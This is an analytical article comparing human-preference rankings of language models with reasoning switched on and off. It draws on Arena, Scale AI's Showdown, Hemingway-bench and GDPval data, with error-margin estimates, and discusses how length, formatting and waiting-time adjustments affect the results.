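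Madur confirms that DeepSeek-V3.1 uses the same weights in both modes. This is probably also true of DeepSeek's next releases, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2, but the study did not include them. Qwen3-235B also has a thinking switch. Arena labels only its non-thinking entry, so the unlabelled one is presumably the thinking variant. For Claude, Arena labels the thinking entry instead.

The evidence that the thinking and non-thinking entries are the same model is weaker for xAI's Grok 4.1 and Grok 4 Fast and for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Arena labels their variants clearly, but the labels do not show whether two entries share weights. In December 2025, Arena renamed its original Grok 4 Fast entry "grok-4-fast-chat" to reflect the specific variant, but "variant" could mean a different mode or a separately tuned model.

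Some apparent pairs do not cleanly compare a model with thinking on and off. Madur points out that Google's Gemini 3 Flash still does a little thinking at its "minimal" setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (High) ranks 60 places above plain GPT-5.1 in mathematics and 21 above it in creative writing, but the plain entry's label does not specify its reasoning effort.

The newest Claude models also offer fewer direct comparisons between thinking on and off. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, says that Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 think by default, so an unlabelled entry for either could well be a thinking one. Users cannot turn off thinking in Claude Fable 5, according to the hosting company Vercel. The last Claude model that Arena added to its text boards in both a plain and a "thinking" version was Opus 4.8, in June 2026. Opus 5 instead appears on the mathematics board at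 two levels of effort, High (1,521) and Max (1,515). Those entries compare more thinking with less, and the difference in score is small enough to be chance.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6

These are the two best-documented pairs. The coding scores come from IT之家's copy of the tables for 5–11 October, and the rest come from the leaderboards Arena published on 22 November.

| Board | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.7, off | Lead | Opus 4.6, on | Opus 4.6, off | Lead |
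|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1,501 | 1,494 | 7 | 1,503 | 1,496 | 7 |
| Creative writing | 1,489 | 1,482 | 7 | 1,498 | 1,482 or less | 16 or more |
| Mathematics | 1,504 | 1,504 or less | 0 or more | 1,516 | 1,504 or less | 12 or more |
| Coding | 1,550 ±6 | 1,546 ±6 | 4 | 1,550 ±6 | 1,548 ±5 | 2 |

The "or less" entries are upper limits, because Arena's mathematics page lists scores only for the top 15 models. Opus 4.7 with thinking on is 15th, and the variant without thinking ranks lower. That variant could have a score of 1,503 or 1,470, so the size of the lead is unclear from the page. The exact figure should be in Arena's downloadable history of category scores. The limits are more useful for Opus 4.6, because its thinking variant ranks well above 15th on both boards.

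All these leads are small. Even a 16-point lead means only about 52 votes in 100. Someone who compared the two variants of Opus 4.7 on a few dozen requests would have almost no chance of noticing which one people prefer.

The overall leads are nevertheless probably real. In October, both variants of Opus 4.7 had an interval of ±4 points, with the same scores as in November. Those intervals run from 1,497 to 1,505 and from 1,490 to 1,498. They overlap slightly, so Arena's ranking rule would not separate the two variants. But overlapping intervals are a poor test of a difference. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the lead is

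√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

and a lead of 7 ± 5.7 excludes zero. For Opus 4.6, the October lead was 6 ± 4.2. In coding, the leads were 4 ± 8.5 and 2 ± 7.8, so neither is distinguishable from a tie.

The errors in the two scores are not fully independent. Both variants face many of the same opponents, and if one of those opponents is rated too high, both variants' scores rise a little. These shared errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, which makes the lead more precise than the formula implies. Direct votes between the two variants have the opposite effect, because a chance win raises one score and lowers the other.

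The November creative-writing page does not give intervals, but they can be estimated from the number of votes. About a sixth of Arena's votes are for creative writing, which would be roughly 11,000 for each variant of Opus 4.7. On the October coding board, a model with 10,404 votes had an interval of ±7. If both variants have intervals of that size, the margin on the lead is about ±10, so Opus 4.7's 7-point lead in creative writing could be chance. Opus 4.6's lead of at least 16 points is probably not chance, so Arena's voters seem to like that model's stories and poems somewhat better when it thinks first.

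### Fourteen other pairs

For the remaining pairs, the November pages give ranks but not scores. The table shows how many places the thinking variant ranks above the non-thinking variant on the boards for all prompts, mathematics and creative writing. A minus sign means the thinking variant ranks lower.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 18 | 30 |
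| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25 | 30 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 47 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 2 | Not listed | −40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 8 | 19 | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −4 | 6 | −15 |
| Qwen3-235B | −33 | 1 | −54 |
| Grok 4.1 | 9 | 23 | −5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | −24 | −21 | 3 |
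| MiMo-V2-Flash | −11 | −4 | −21 |

In mathematics, the thinking variant is ahead in 11 of 13 pairs, by a median of 18 places. The two exceptions, Grok 4 Fast and MiMo-V2-Flash, are poor tests. There is doubt about their weights, and according to Arena's changelog, their thinking variants joined the text board about two months after the non-thinking ones. The two variants of each model therefore faced partly different prompts and opponents, and the rating formula corrects for stronger opponents but not for a change in what people ask.

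In creative writing, the thinking variant ranks higher in seven pairs and lower in seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks 76th overall with thinking on and 81st with it off, and the thinking variant's 47-place lead in mathematics is the largest in the table. In creative writing, however, it ranks 47th with thinking on and 37th with it off. Grok 4.1 also ranks higher overall and in mathematics with thinking on, but five places lower in creative writing.

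On the creative-writing board, scores fall from 1,482 in 15th place to 1,266 for IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, which seems to rank around 300th, an average of about three-quarters of a point per place. Sonnet 4.5's ten-place drop with thinking on is therefore roughly 7 or 8 points, and Grok 4.1's drop is about 4. The random error on a lead is about that large even for models with far more votes than most, so neither drop is good evidence that thinking made the writing worse.

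The six Claude models in the table were on the site before Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have collected many votes since then. This does not bias the lead within a pair as long as both variants receive the new prompts, but the leads for Opus 4.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are based on somewhat different mixes of requests.

### Whether thinking hurts creative writing

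Most Claude models do not show the penalty we would expect if thinking generally hurt writing. Across eight Claude pairs, including Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the thinking variant ranks higher in creative writing in seven. If thinking made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 3.5% of the time. Opus 4.5 is one of the seven, even though its thinking-off variant had the higher expert advantage.

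The effect of thinking is harder to judge for DeepSeek's models. In creative writing, V3.1 ranks 113th with thinking and 140th without it. Terminus, a refinement of V3.1 that joined the leaderboard a month later, ranks 147th with thinking and 107th without it. By the rough conversion from ranks to points, thinking went from a gain of about 20 points to a loss of about 30. A modest update would be unlikely to change the effect of thinking that much.

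Chance could account for much of the swing. On the October coding board, a model with 911 votes had an interval of ±20 points. If all four DeepSeek scores were that uncertain, the margin on the swing would be about ±40 points, and the estimated swing is 50. The next two releases, V3.2-Exp and V3.2, also rank lower in creative writing with thinking on, by 32 and 15 places. After three deficits in a row, it is plausible that thinking slightly hurts DeepSeek's later models, but V3.1 doesn't fit that pattern.

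Qwen3-235B has the largest deficit. Its thinking variant ranks 222nd in creative writing and its non-thinking variant 168th, a difference of perhaps 40 points. If each score had an interval of ±20, the margin on the difference would be only ±28, so the difference is probably real unless the pair had very few votes. The thinking variant also ranks 33 places lower overall, which suggests that voters disliked more than its creative writing. The two variants are practically level in mathematics, perhaps because the thinking variant's better accuracy there made up for whatever else voters disliked.

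The evidence fits an effect that varies by developer better than a general penalty for thinking. The effect is slightly positive for Claude, probably negative for Qwen3-235B, and perhaps negative for DeepSeek's later models. Anthropic may have trained its models to use their thinking to plan a piece of writing, or the Claude models may think very little when asked for a poem. Arena's rankings don't show which explanation is right.

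### Comparing the gaps between subjects

A clear lead in mathematics and an uncertain one in creative writing would not show that thinking helps mathematics more. With thinking on, Opus 4.7 leads by 7 ± 6 points overall and by 7 ± 10 in creative writing. The two leads are the same size, but only the overall interval excludes zero because the creative-writing board has fewer votes.

The right quantity is the difference between the two leads. Write m for mathematics and w for creative writing:

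G = (on_m − off_m) − (on_w − off_w)

A positive G means that thinking helps more in mathematics. As with expert advantage, the arbitrary level of each board cancels out. If the four scores have independent errors with margins h1 to h4, then

margin of G ≈ √(h1² + h2² + h3² + h4²)

Mathematics scores are not available for both variants of Opus 4.7, but the same calculation works for coding. The thinking variant leads by 4 points in coding and about 7 in creative writing, so G is −3, with a margin of √(6² + 6² + 7² + 7²) ≈ 13. Thinking could help coding by up to 10 points more than creative writing, or up to 16 points less. The votes are compatible with a modest version of the 2024 pattern and with its reverse.

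With thinking on, Opus 4.6 leads by 2 points in coding and by at least 16 in creative writing. G is therefore −14 or lower, again with a margin of about 13, so the range just excludes zero. Taken at face value, thinking helps this model's creative writing more than its coding, the opposite of what the 2024 result would suggest. This conclusion is fragile because the creative-writing margins are estimates, the two boards are six weeks apart, and it is easy to find one striking result among many comparisons.

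The ranks are weak evidence in the other direction for mathematics. Among the 13 pairs with ranks in both subjects, the thinking variant's lead is larger in mathematics for nine pairs, larger in creative writing for three, and the same in both for Claude Sonnet 4. If thinking helped equally in the two subjects, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. This count weights Opus 4.5's six-place difference the same as Sonnet 4.5's 57-place difference, so a test based on scores could give stronger or weaker evidence.

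With the individual votes, an analyst could use a bootstrap instead of assuming independent errors. In each round, the analyst would draw a random sample of votes as large as the original set, with repeats allowed, then refit both boards and calculate G. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval for G. This also accounts for prompts that belong to both categories, which the simple formula does not. Drawing whole visitors instead of single votes would account for people who vote many times. Arena's downloadable history consists of leaderboards, so it would supply the scores for G but not the votes for the bootstrap.

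With a single pair of variants, detecting a 10-point difference between mathematics and creative writing would take about 340,000 votes per variant, five times as many as Opus 4.7 had. Each of the four scores would need a margin of about ±5. On the October coding board, a margin of ±6 took about 18,700 votes, so ±5 would take around 27,000, and only about 8% of Arena's votes are for mathematics.

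Combining pairs is more practical. If 15 pairs each had a margin of ±25 points on G, their average would have a margin of about ±6.5, enough to detect a 10-point difference. The average should give more weight to pairs with more votes, and the analysis should check whether G varies between pairs by more than chance would explain. Judging by the ranks for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, it may well vary that much, and each developer's models would then need a separate average.

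## Votes cast during ordinary chats

Scale AI's Showdown collects votes from people who are chatting with models for their own purposes, whereas people visit Arena to compare models. Scale AI gives Showdown users an application that offers models from many companies and occasionally asks them to compare two answers. The published results are less favorable to thinking than Arena's. In 2025, thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts but not overall, and GPT-5 ranked lower the more it thought.

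### How Showdown collects votes

When the application offers a comparison, the user can decline before seeing either answer. A user who accepts gets one answer from the model they were already talking to and one from another model. The two answers stream side by side, without model names. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and suggests switching to the winning model. After either "both" vote, it keeps the current model's answer.

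This design gives the current model an advantage. Someone who has spent ten minutes planning a holiday with GPT-4.1 chose that model and may like its manner, and the rival has to continue a conversation that GPT-4.1 helped write. Scale AI's rating formula includes a term for whether a model is the current one, which removes the average advantage but not a handicap that affects some models more than others. On Arena, o3 and o4-mini did notably worse when they had to continue another model's text, so Showdown may underrate them.

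GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model in the application, but votes are spread more evenly than usage because Scale AI favors pairs with few votes when it chooses which models to compare. Like Arena's best possible ranks, Showdown's ranks place a model below only the models that clearly beat it.

Scale AI does not release the votes behind the ranking. It also holds back similar data for 60 days so that developers cannot train on it. This protects the ranking from the kind of tuning that critics of Arena worry about, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from rechecking the results or splitting them by task.

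### Voters and prompts

SEAL Showdown's voters are contributors to Scale's Outlier platform (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). Nobody pays them to vote. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they regard the app as a perk because it gives them free use of models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. Scale labels data for AI, so many of them have probably also been paid to judge AI answers. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, describes Arena's voters as researchers, engineers and other technically minded early adopters. Neither group is a random sample of chatbot users.

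Showdown's voters have a median age of 31. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Scale AI says 88.6% have a college degree, but its "college" group includes people who are still enrolled, so the true share is lower. Users who cast fewer than 20 votes account for 95.3% of the voting, so a few enthusiasts are unlikely to decide the ranking.

Most prompts are conversational: questions, small talk and requests to write something. Coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%. The technical shares are higher under Arena's own labels (26% for coding and 7% for mathematics), but its categories overlap. Caoui gave each English-language Arena conversation from April to July 2025 a single topic, and classed 13.1% as coding and 4.1% as mathematics. By that method, the two sites have nearly the same share of technical prompts. Both shares are far higher than ChatGPT's,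 where Caoui found that coding and mathematics made up a combined 5.1% of conversations in 2025.

### Claude with thinking on and off

In the ranking of 20 September 2025, all three Claude models listed both with and without thinking scored lower with it on. Opus 4.1 had 1,067 points with thinking and 1,094 without, Opus 4 had 1,039 and 1,066, and Sonnet 4 had 1,033 and 1,075. On the usual rating scale, the non-thinking variants would win 54% to 56% of votes against the thinking ones. The two variants' confidence intervals do not overlap for any of the three models.

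These scores include adjustments for length, formatting and waiting time, and the adjustments account for much of the gap. Scale AI also published ranks with no adjustment and with one adjustment at a time:

| Model | Thinking | No adjustment | Waiting time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Off | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | On | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
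| Claude Opus 4 | Off | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | On | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The unadjusted votes show no benefit from thinking for any of the three models. Both Opus models rank the same with thinking on or off, and only Sonnet 4 shows a clear loss, ranking lower with thinking on.

Scale AI also examined votes that directly compared the thinking and non-thinking variants of the same model. It grouped these votes by prompt difficulty, combining its five levels into easy (levels 1 and 2), moderate (3) and difficult (4 and 5). The thinking variants did better on difficult prompts, but thinking had little effect on the rest. Scale AI concluded that difficult prompts were too rare to change the overall ranking.

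As a made-up example, if a thinking variant won 55% of votes on difficult prompts and half of all other votes, and difficult prompts accounted for 15% of votes, its overall win rate would be 50.75%. That is a lead of about 5 Elo points, which would be hard to detect.

The difficulty levels measure how much education a prompt requires more than how much reasoning it requires. One of Scale AI's example level-4 prompts asks for a comparison of two attention mechanisms, which are components of language models. Someone who knows the subject could answer without much deliberation. Level 5 includes Olympiad problems, where long reasoning is more obviously useful, but such prompts are rare. Even so, the result agrees with Arena's finding that reasoning models do relatively better on expert prompts, and it comes from a better-controlled comparison.

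### Adjusting for waiting time

Showdown's users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users subconsciously take a delay as a sign of a more thorough answer, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

Style control therefore subtracts points from a model for each extra second of waiting. Suppose voters split evenly between a model with thinking on and the same model with thinking off, the thinking variant takes 20 seconds longer, and the fitted penalty is 1.5 points per second. The adjusted ranking would then put the thinking variant 30 points behind, despite the even vote.

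Whether adjusting scores for response time is fair depends on why people prefer slower answers. If they mistake delay for care, the adjustment removes a bias. But a model may also take longer because a prompt needs more thought, and give a better answer as a result. The adjustment would then attribute the improvement to the waiting time and subtract it from the model's score, removing part of the benefit that a comparison of thinking variants is supposed to measure.

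The site could separate the two explanations with an experiment that delays some finished answers by a random number of seconds. The delay cannot improve an answer, so any extra votes would be due to the wait itself. Scale AI's report describes no such experiment, so the unadjusted ranks are the safer guide to which variant people prefer.

Waiting time only partly explains why the thinking variants fall behind. Adjusting for answer length alone separates the two modes of Opus 4 by five places and those of Sonnet 4 by six, more than adjusting for waiting time alone. This suggests that the thinking variants also wrote longer answers. However, longer answers take longer to load, so each adjustment probably picks up some of the other's effect.

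Caoui used Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate how much voters valued various features of models and their answers. Voters liked reasoning models overall, but less than other models with equal benchmark scores. In one version of the estimates, a reasoning model would win about 41% of decided votes against an otherwise identical non-reasoning model. To break even, it would need to score about 11 points higher on a 100-point benchmark index.

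Caoui attributes this to slow responses, but his Arena data contain no response times, and Showdown's data suggest the opposite. It seems at least as likely that, because reasoning training raises benchmark scores, a reasoning model may match a non-reasoning model on benchmarks while being weaker at what benchmarks do not cover. Holding benchmark scores equal also removes much of what reasoning contributes, so the 41% is not an estimate of how people would react to switching thinking on.

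### Length, formatting and tone

On Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Assuming that being shown on the left or right made no difference, the remaining 13% were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the longer answer 73.5%, a lead of about 177 rating points, which is far larger than any gap between thinking and non-thinking variants of Claude. Length may not account for the whole lead, because the models that write more may also write better. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

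Arena's data also show a strong effect of length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length mattered most and that headers, bold text and lists were secondary. In Chen and colleagues' later analysis, the coefficient for length was about eight times that for headers, which had the largest effect of the formatting features.

Voters do not all agree about length, though. Caoui models the value voters place on a longer answer as a bell curve with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Under that model, about 26% of voters would choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers to a typical prompt.

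Caoui also found that the effect of style depends on the task. Extra length helped most in writing, casual conversation, information seeking and practical advice. Tables helped with information and advice but did little for writing, or even hurt it. More complex wording helped in mathematics and coding but hurt in most requests for practical advice. A single adjustment for style across all prompts is therefore too strong for some tasks and too weak for others.

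Formatting particularly affected OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on Showdown. The application displays Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type, as formatted text. But the two models did not use Markdown consistently when called through OpenAI's programming interface, and Scale AI showed their answers unchanged and did not instruct them to add formatting. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth and raised o4-mini's score considerably, though not its rank.

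In Caoui's Arena data, o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers, far more than most other models, so their plain formatting on Showdown was not a fixed trait. The difference probably comes from how each site calls the models. A reader who saw only Showdown's unadjusted ranking could easily have blamed reasoning for what was partly a formatting problem.

Tone affects votes on Arena too, and Showdown does not adjust for it. Chen and colleagues had a language model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, positive ones 59%, and very negative ones 54%. The very negative answers probably won because some people ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed by politeness. Emojis had almost no effect in this analysis, but Caoui found a small advantage for answers that contain them. He also found that the preference for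 a positive tone disappears or slightly reverses for coding.

### GPT-5 at three levels of effort

In November 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* reported results for GPT-5 that surprised the company. GPT-5 Chat, the non-reasoning version, tied for first place with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The reasoning version ranked 14th of 22 entries at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high.

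The table includes DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated release of DeepSeek's reasoning model, for comparison. The coding and non-coding rankings cover only 18 entries because they leave out the Claude 4.5 models.

| Model | Adjusted for style | Not adjusted | Coding prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
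| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21 | 13 | 6 | 17 |

The three effort levels are settings of one model, so neither size nor training data can explain the difference between them. Low and medium effort share 18th place in the unadjusted ranking, so Scale AI's statement that the order is the same with and without the style adjustment is only partly true. High effort does worse either way. Under Showdown's ranking rule, its unadjusted 20th place means that 19 entries clearly beat it, and these must include GPT-5 at low and medium effort. The adjustment for waiting time therefore cannot be the only reason high effort came last.

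The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Chat is harder to interpret. OpenAI built GPT-5 Chat for conversation, and Scale AI notes that OpenAI optimized the reasoning version for developers who use it in coding tools and agents. GPT-5 Chat's tone may also have helped it.

The unadjusted ranking is also evidence against a general dislike of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with thinking on) were both tied for first place. Five of the bottom six entries were OpenAI reasoning models: o3, o4-mini and the three GPT-5 settings. A fault specific to OpenAI's models, or to the way Scale AI called them, would explain these results better.

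Plain formatting is one possible explanation for GPT-5's poor result on Showdown. On its early March 2026 board, Scale AI put an asterisk beside only three models: o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 at medium effort. Since o3 and o4-mini are the two with the formatting problem, GPT-5 may have had it too. Arena's voters rank GPT-5 at high effort 13 places above GPT-5 Chat overall, so the poor result does not carry over to every group of voters.

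### Coding prompts

At low effort, GPT-5 ranked two places higher on coding than on Showdown's other prompts, and at medium and high effort it ranked slightly lower. It should have done much better on coding if it had ranked low only because Showdown's prompts are conversational.

GPT-5's small gain on coding prompts at low effort means little, because Showdown's ranks improve automatically when there are fewer votes. Fewer votes widen the confidence intervals, so fewer models clearly beat any given one. If coding accounts for 12.4% of votes, its intervals are about 2.8 times as wide as those for all prompts together. The average rank of the 18 entries is 8.6 on non-coding prompts and 6.6 on coding prompts, an improvement of two places that reflects no change in quality. GPT-5 at low effort also gained two places. At medium and high effort it lost places despite this effect, which makes those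 results more convincing.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 ranked sixth on coding but 17th on other prompts and overall. Wider confidence intervals must account for some of this 11-place difference, especially as the model had only just joined the leaderboard and may have had few votes. Llama 4 Maverick, which does not reason, also gained five places on coding. But no other model gained more than six, so R1 probably had a real advantage on coding.

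The Claude variants with thinking on also trailed their non-thinking counterparts by less on coding than on other prompts: Opus 4 by one place instead of five, Sonnet 4 by three instead of six, and Opus 4.1 by zero instead of four. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 result, but wider intervals would also produce it even if thinking had no effect, particularly since all three non-thinking variants ranked first on coding and could not rise. Scores with intervals for each group of prompts would show which explanation is right.

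### A test with annotators

Scale AI also checked whether voting in the middle of a conversation had put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. It asked annotators to write prompts that would bring out differences between GPT-5 and other models, and then to choose between the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-5 won a majority of comparisons against only one of 12 opponents, o4-mini, with 53%.

It lost clearly to nine of the other models. Its win rate was 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26% against Claude Opus 4.1 and 31% against GPT-4.1, and its highest against any of the nine was 35%. With about 80 comparisons per opponent, chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these losses. The results against o3 (45%), Llama 4 Maverick (46%) and o4-mini are too close to call.

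Scale AI reports 846 comparisons in total, but the counts for the 12 opponents add up to 918. Scale AI does not explain the difference, though one figure might include ties and the other exclude them. The difference of 72 is too small to reverse the nine clear losses.

These win rates include no deduction for slow answers, so they strengthen the evidence that people preferred GPT-5's rivals. Formatting or length could still explain the preference, since the annotators saw both. Scale AI also didn't include GPT-5 Chat among the opponents or test the effort levels separately, so the experiment supports GPT-5's low rank but not the claim that more thinking made it worse.

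### Differences between professions

Showdown records its users' job titles, so researchers can test whether people in different professions prefer different models. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 583,043 opening prompts and 108,176 comparisons in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*. Software engineers used chatbots mainly to solve problems (71% of their prompts). Legal and policy professionals asked for help with writing and language unusually often (32%), slightly more often than they asked for information.

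Professionals also asked harder questions in their own fields. Of the medical prompts from medical professionals, 61.2% were of high difficulty, as were 50.7% of the legal prompts from legal professionals. Thinking helped Claude on difficult prompts, so doctors and lawyers may benefit from it more than the average user, but the study did not compare thinking variants by profession.

To test whether profession affects votes, the researchers fitted two versions of the rating formula, one with the same model scores for everyone and one that let the scores vary by profession. They then measured how much better the second version predicted the votes. If profession made no difference, their measure of this improvement would average 209, with a standard deviation of about 20. It was 392.6. When they also allowed for prompt topic, it fell to 304.7, still far too high to be chance. Topic accounts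 for roughly half of the excess, so much of the apparent difference between professions comes from what people ask about.

With over 100,000 votes, even small differences in taste can pass such a test. Gu and colleagues' clearest example comes from 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, in which software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 entries (Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each with thinking on and off) higher than other users did. The engineers therefore favored a family of models, and the study does not report that they cared more about thinking.

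Those coding comparisons would be about 30% of the full set, well above the 12.4% that Scale AI reported in September 2025. The studies may define coding differently, or people may have started asking for more help with coding. If the higher figure is right, Showdown's votes are much more technical than its description as a record of everyday chat suggests.

### Rankings in 2026

By early March 2026, thinking seemed to hurt Claude's rank less. The table compares Scale AI's ranks on that board with the style-adjusted ranks from November 2025.

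| Model | November, thinking off | November, thinking on | March, thinking off | March, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not listed | Not listed | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 11 | 17 | 18 |

The non-thinking variant still ranked higher in four of the five pairs, but by only one or two places. In the fifth, Opus 4.5, the newest of these models, ranked one place higher with thinking on. That lead is too small to establish a preference, but Opus 4.5 does not show the penalty for thinking seen in older Claude models.

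OpenAI's chat versions still ranked well above its reasoning versions. GPT-5.2's chat version tied for first place with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google reasoning model, while GPT-5.2 at medium effort ranked 11th. GPT-5's chat version ranked eighth and its reasoning version 24th.

By late May, Scale Labs rated Claude Opus 4.7 almost the same with thinking on (1,063.1 points from 6,100 votes) as with thinking off (1,062.2 points from 5,400 votes). The 0.9-point lead for thinking corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.1%. In Arena's much larger sample, thinking led by 7 points in October.

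Both variants tied for first place with Claude Opus 4.6 and the chat version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model running at medium effort, came next with 1,053 points, 17 behind GPT-5.2's chat version. With that gap, people comparing the two would be expected to pick the older model about 52% of the time.

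## Judgments by specialists

Specialists should be more likely than ordinary voters to notice errors that a reasoning model avoids. When professionals judged long pieces of office work, reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o. Doctors and teachers favored reasoning models less consistently, and both groups ranked a version of GPT-4o above some reasoning models and below another. Professional writers ranked reasoning models highest, though it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed.

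### Professional writers

The judges for Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, score each for overall quality, and rate eight narrower qualities, such as creativity, coherence, humor and whether the model understood what the user implied. The first version of the ranking used more than 5,000 comparisons.

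The prompts cover creative, business and everyday writing. Many are ordinary requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, and others are deliberately hard, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. This mix is probably closer to the "personal writing" in OpenAI's 2024 test than Arena's creative-writing board is, because the board leaves out most everyday correspondence. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, doesn't report how often its judges agree.

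In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, which always reasons before answering, led the 35 models with 1,118 points, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075. Kimi K3, set to maximum reasoning, tied for fourth with 1,066. The models that clearly answer without reasoning ranked much lower: GPT-5.2 Chat was 23rd (991), Kimi K2 Instruct 33rd (885) and Llama 4 Maverick 34th (806).

The models' ages could explain most of that gap. Kimi's score rises with each release, from 885 for K2 to 993 for K2.5, 1,026 for K2.6 and 1,066 for K3, so K3's lead over K2 may not come from reasoning. Reasoning also does not guarantee a high rank, since Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning scored 915, 76 points below GPT-5.2 Chat. If Surge AI uses the usual rating scale, GPT-5.2 Chat would win about 61% of votes between them.

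Claude Opus 4.8 appears twice, as "Adaptive/Default" with 1,039 points and as "default" with 1,038. Adaptive thinking is Anthropic's name for letting the model decide how much to think, so the first entry probably had thinking on and the second had it off. The margin of error on the one-point difference is about ±26 points. That is too wide to detect a benefit as small as the 7 points that thinking gave Opus 4.7 in creative writing on Arena, but a large benefit or penalty from thinking is unlikely.

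The other pair is GPT-5.2 Chat and GPT-5.2, which scored 955. The chat version's lead of 36 ± 30 points is probably real, but Surge AI labels the other entry only "default", so it is unclear how much that model thought, if at all. The judges found GPT-5.2 excellent at professional emails and marketing copy but weak at more creative tasks, which seems to resemble the 2024 pattern. But they judged Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model, similarly, finding its business writing competent and its creative writing strained, so a model can apparently have that profile without reasoning training.

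### Work in 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with people on realistic professional tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours and might produce a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

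The published results cover 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The table shows how often each OpenAI model beat the human, not counting ties as wins. The last column uses the usual rating formula to convert those percentages into a lead over GPT-4o.

| Model | Type | Beat the human's work | Implied lead over GPT-4o |
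|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 12.5% | – |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 29.1% | 183 points |
| o3 | Reasoning | 35.2% | 232 points |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 39.0% | 260 points |

The last column is a rough estimate because each percentage compares a model with a human, not with another model. A 232-point lead implies that experts would choose o3's work over GPT-4o's about 79% of the time, but the conversion treats ties as losses and assumes that each model has one fixed strength against every opponent. In at least 52% of cases (100 − 35.2 − 12.5), neither o3 nor GPT-4o beat the human, and without that assumption the percentages don't show which model's work an expert would have preferred in those cases.

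Experts would still very likely prefer o3's work to GPT-4o's overall, since o3's beat a professional's much more often. Reasoning probably accounts for only part of the difference, because GPT-4o is the oldest of the four models and many tasks require finished files, which also takes skill with software. Running o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort gives better evidence of the effect of reasoning. Both models did better with more effort, whereas on Showdown GPT-5 ranked lower the more it reasoned.

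The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but all models did poorly in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks a person could finish in under two hours. Results for a single occupation are weak evidence because they are based on only five tasks.

GPT-5 did best on plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other file type, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Experts particularly liked the appearance of Claude's work and the accuracy of GPT-5's. Patwardhan and colleagues discuss these differences only for the leading models. They do not discuss whether GPT-4o came closer to the reasoning models on written documents than on spreadsheets, which is more relevant here.

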